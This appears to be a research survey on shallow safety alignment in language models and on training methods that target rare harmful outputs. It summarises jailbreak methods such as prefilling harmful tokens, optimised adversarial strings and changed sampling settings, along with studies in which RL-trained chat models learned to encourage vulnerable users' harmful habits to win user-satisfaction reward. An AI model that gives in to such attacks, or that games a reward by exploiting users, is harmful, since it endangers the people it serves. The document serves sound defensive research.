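In 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of two model families' answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the version of the model without safety training was made to start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

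The probability of a particular harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. Training can therefore make the whole answer very unlikely by suppressing the opening alone. Once the model almost always begins with a refusal, its rollouts almost never contain a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues argue that the model then receives hardly any penalty for how it would continue after one.

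When the probability of a harmful answer depends on one early choice, it can rise sharply if the sampling settings change. Suppose the model picks between two opening tokens, a refusal and a compliant one, with odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of the refusal. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces the odds to their square root, 100 to 1. If nearly every compliant opening leads to a harmful answer, the probability of harm rises about a hundredfold.

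Qi and colleagues wrote examples that began with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal, to train the model on situations it rarely reached by itself. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples, together with ordinary requests. Half the time, the examples included up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on 330 harmful requests.

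| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding an optimised string of text to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little usefulness. Its win rate against an older model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The last row of the table is the closest to repeated sampling. It shows that training on unlikely openings can reduce harm that appears only after many tries, although attacks still worked on about one request in nine.

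Qi and colleagues tested models from 2023 and early 2024, but later work has found a related weakness. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) report that about half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful instructions begin with the same phrase. In a controlled experiment, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, within roughly 100 training steps. This suggests the model was memorising a response rather than learning to judge the request.

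Further fine-tuning also easily weakened such refusals. After Mistral-7B had learned fixed refusals, 23.9% of its responses to a set of harmful requests were harmful, and fine-tuning it further on harmless data raised this to 86.5%. When the refusals explained what was wrong with each request, the share was lower but still rose from 10.5% to 70.1%. These experiments used supervised examples rather than reinforcement learning. They suggest that a low harm probability measured just after safety training may not last through later training.

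### How later training can amplify rare behaviour

The same sampling limit also offers some protection, because training cannot directly reward a harmful answer that the model never gives. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) call this a safety buffer in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 chat models with GRPO on simulated conversations, with user satisfaction as the reward. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist, and half of the users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use. The model could earn a high reward either by encouraging these habits or by being supportive without encouraging them.

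In this setting, larger chat models were less likely to exploit vulnerable users. The protection came from their safety training rather than their size. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation.

The buffer was less reliable than it first appeared. At the start of training, the Qwen1.5 chat models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters showed no special tendency to exploit vulnerable users. The 4-billion-parameter model stayed that way for the first half of training, then changed sharply and ended up worse than two even smaller models. In two other settings, larger models learned more harmful behaviour than smaller ones.

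Eshuijs and colleagues could not predict the outcome of training from 100 samples taken beforehand. A low starting probability might explain part of this. If a model encouraged vulnerable users 1% of the time, there would be a 37% chance that 100 samples would contain no example. But the training run included about 1,500 answers to such users, of which about 15 would show the behaviour. Once the reward favoured those answers, each update would make them more common, so the next update would have more of them to reinforce. A rare behaviour that safety training left in place could become more common in the same way.

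### Harm that the judge misses

Sampling a harmful answer helps training remove the behaviour only if the judge classifies the answer as harmful. Lee and colleagues used Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability of harm instead of a written verdict. Before training, they tested it on 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. Jev rated 30 of them safe with at least 93% confidence, but it never rated a harmless response harmful with that much confidence.

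During training, a second judge checked for harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. When the reward was Jev's probability, the rate of such answers fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven of them. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful prompts. Harm that Jev could detect usually fell faster, so the answers it missed made up a growing share of the remaining harmful answers.

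The result was worse when Lee and colleagues turned Jev's probability into a pass or fail. Confidently passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. The attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed the increase.

These figures probably overstate how much harm remained. In a separate audit of two runs that used the probability reward, people labelled only 13.3% of the suspicious passed answers as harmful, and they often disagreed with each other. But other judges missed many of the same harmful answers. The strongest language models tested as judges caught only one of the ten passed answers that people labelled harmful.

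More sampling cannot correct such errors. An answer the judge wrongly labels harmless gets the same reward as a harmless one, so the reward gap in the penalty formula is zero and the penalty does not reduce its probability.

### Finding more failures to train on

One remedy is to train on prompts where the model fails more often. In the rewording experiment described earlier, rewording one query raised the probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. With eight rollouts per group, about one group in a million would include a harmful answer to the original query, compared with 93% of groups for the reworded query. Training on reworded queries and jailbreaks can therefore provide a signal that the original queries almost never give. Whether this removes the rare failure on the original query depends on how well the training transfers between wordings, and it may miss other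 kinds of failure.

Zhao and colleagues look for unlikely outputs instead of different prompts. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to sample answers that the main model could give but that earn a low reward. Its target gives each answer a probability proportional to

π(y|x) × e^(−b × r(y))

where b controls how strongly it favours low rewards. This reverses the formula for the penalty, so it multiplies the odds of harm instead of dividing them. If b times the reward gap is 7, a harm probability of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 10%. A group of eight samples from that distribution contains a harmful answer more than half the time. RePULSe then reduces the main model's probability of giving the low-reward answers, alongside ordinary training on the main model's own rollouts.

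In the DistilGPT2 experiment, RePULSe kept reducing the probability of bad outputs after the standard methods had levelled off, with almost the same average reward. Sampling from two models takes about twice the computation per update, so Zhao and colleagues gave RePULSe half as many updates to keep the comparison fair. They also report a better balance between high average reward and few bad outputs in larger experiments, and greater resistance to attacks. RePULSe still depends on the reward model to identify harmful outputs and on its second model to generate each kind of failure.

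### Guarantees about average harm

Another approach sets a limit on harm and tests whether the trained model meets it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's comparisons of answers and uses it to train the language model. A variant called Safe RLHF trains a separate cost model to score harmfulness and requires the average cost to stay below a limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety test on prompts held back from training. If a high-confidence upper bound on the average cost exceeds the limit, the method returns no model.

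They prove that the probability of returning an unsafe model is no higher than a level the developer chooses. Here, "unsafe" means that the average cost is above a set limit, so the guarantee does not rule out rare but very harmful answers. If 999 of 1,000 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 500, the average is about −0.5, which satisfies a limit of zero.

A developer could instead give each harmful answer a cost of 1 and each harmless answer a cost of 0, so that the average cost is the harm probability. The choice of statistical test then matters a great deal. Chittepu and colleagues use Student's t-test, which estimates uncertainty from the variation in the sample. If none of 30 sampled answers were harmful, the sample would have no variation, and the upper bound on the harm probability would be zero. An exact calculation requires about 30,000 harmless answers in a row to show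 with 95% confidence that the harm probability is below 1 in 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality, which they offer as an alternative, would require about 150 million.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the limit on average cost with a constraint on the whole distribution of costs. For every cost level, the trained model must be no more likely to exceed it than a reference model. This prevents training from offsetting a few much worse answers with many small improvements, but it does not require the worst answers to become rarer than in the reference model.

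### Training against the worst answers

Training can also optimise the worst results directly. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward among the worst fraction α of answers. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of RLHF that maximises CVaR instead of the average reward over all answers.

With a reward of 1 for harmless answers and 0 for harmful ones, the CVaR for one prompt is 1 − p/α as long as the harm probability p is below α. If α is 1%, a fall in p counts 100 times as much as in ordinary training. But if p is 5%, the worst 1% of answers are all harmful, and reducing p to 4% doesn't change the CVaR. Graded rewards ease this problem, because training can still make the worst answers less harmful. CVaR also doesn't make failures appear more often during training, and Zhao and colleagues note that such methods usually need many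 samples.

Applying pass@k training to harm leads to a similar problem. The natural objective is to minimise the chance of at least one harmful answer among k, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. As with pass@k, each prompt's gradient gets a weight of k(1 − p)^(k − 1). The table compares this weight with ordinary training and with a mixture over values of k that applies MaxRL's weights to harmful answers.

| Harm probability, p | Single answer | Any harm among 100 | Mixture of k = 1 to 100 |
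|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 90.6 | 95.2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 37.0 | 63.4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.003 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | practically 0 | 2.0 |

With k = 100, a prompt that produces a harmful answer 10% of the time gets almost no weight, because 100 answers to it will almost certainly include a harmful one. Training therefore does little to reduce harm on the prompts where it is most common.

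The objective can even favour a model that gives harmful answers much more often. Suppose an update lowers the probability of a harmful answer from 0.1% to 0.09% on one prompt and raises it from 10% to 50% on another. The chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 falls by 0.9 percentage points on the first prompt and rises by only 0.003 points on the second. The objective therefore favours the update, even though the average probability of a harmful answer rises from about 5% to 25%.

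The mixture avoids this flaw because, as in MaxRL, its weight never falls below 1, and it still puts most of the emphasis on rare failures. A simpler option is to add the ordinary single-answer penalty to the penalty for any harm among k. Neither change helps when training never samples a harmful answer, so a developer would also need better prompts or a method like RePULSe to find failures.

### Comparing the two kinds of training

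No published study appears to train one version of a model on a single-sample safety objective and another on a many-sample one, then compare how often each causes harm at large k. Balashankar and colleagues come closest. They train models to do well against an attacker who samples N answers and keeps the most harmful one, which they treat as a worst-of-N procedure.

Their method first converts each reward into a rank among the reference model's answers to the same prompt. It then transforms these ranks to suit the worst-of-N procedure and runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the result. They report gains of up to 3% to 8% over standard methods across worst-of-N and best-of-N tests, measured by how often the trained model's selected answer beats the base model's. A model can win even when its worst answer is harmful, if the base model's is worse.

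A direct test would train two copies of one model with the same prompts, judge and number of rollouts. Training would penalise both copies for each harmful answer, and would also penalise the second whenever any of k answers to a prompt was harmful. Researchers would then sample each copy thousands of times on new prompts and have people check the flagged answers. They would also need to report average harm, since a model could improve at large k while becoming more dangerous on the prompts where it already fails most often.
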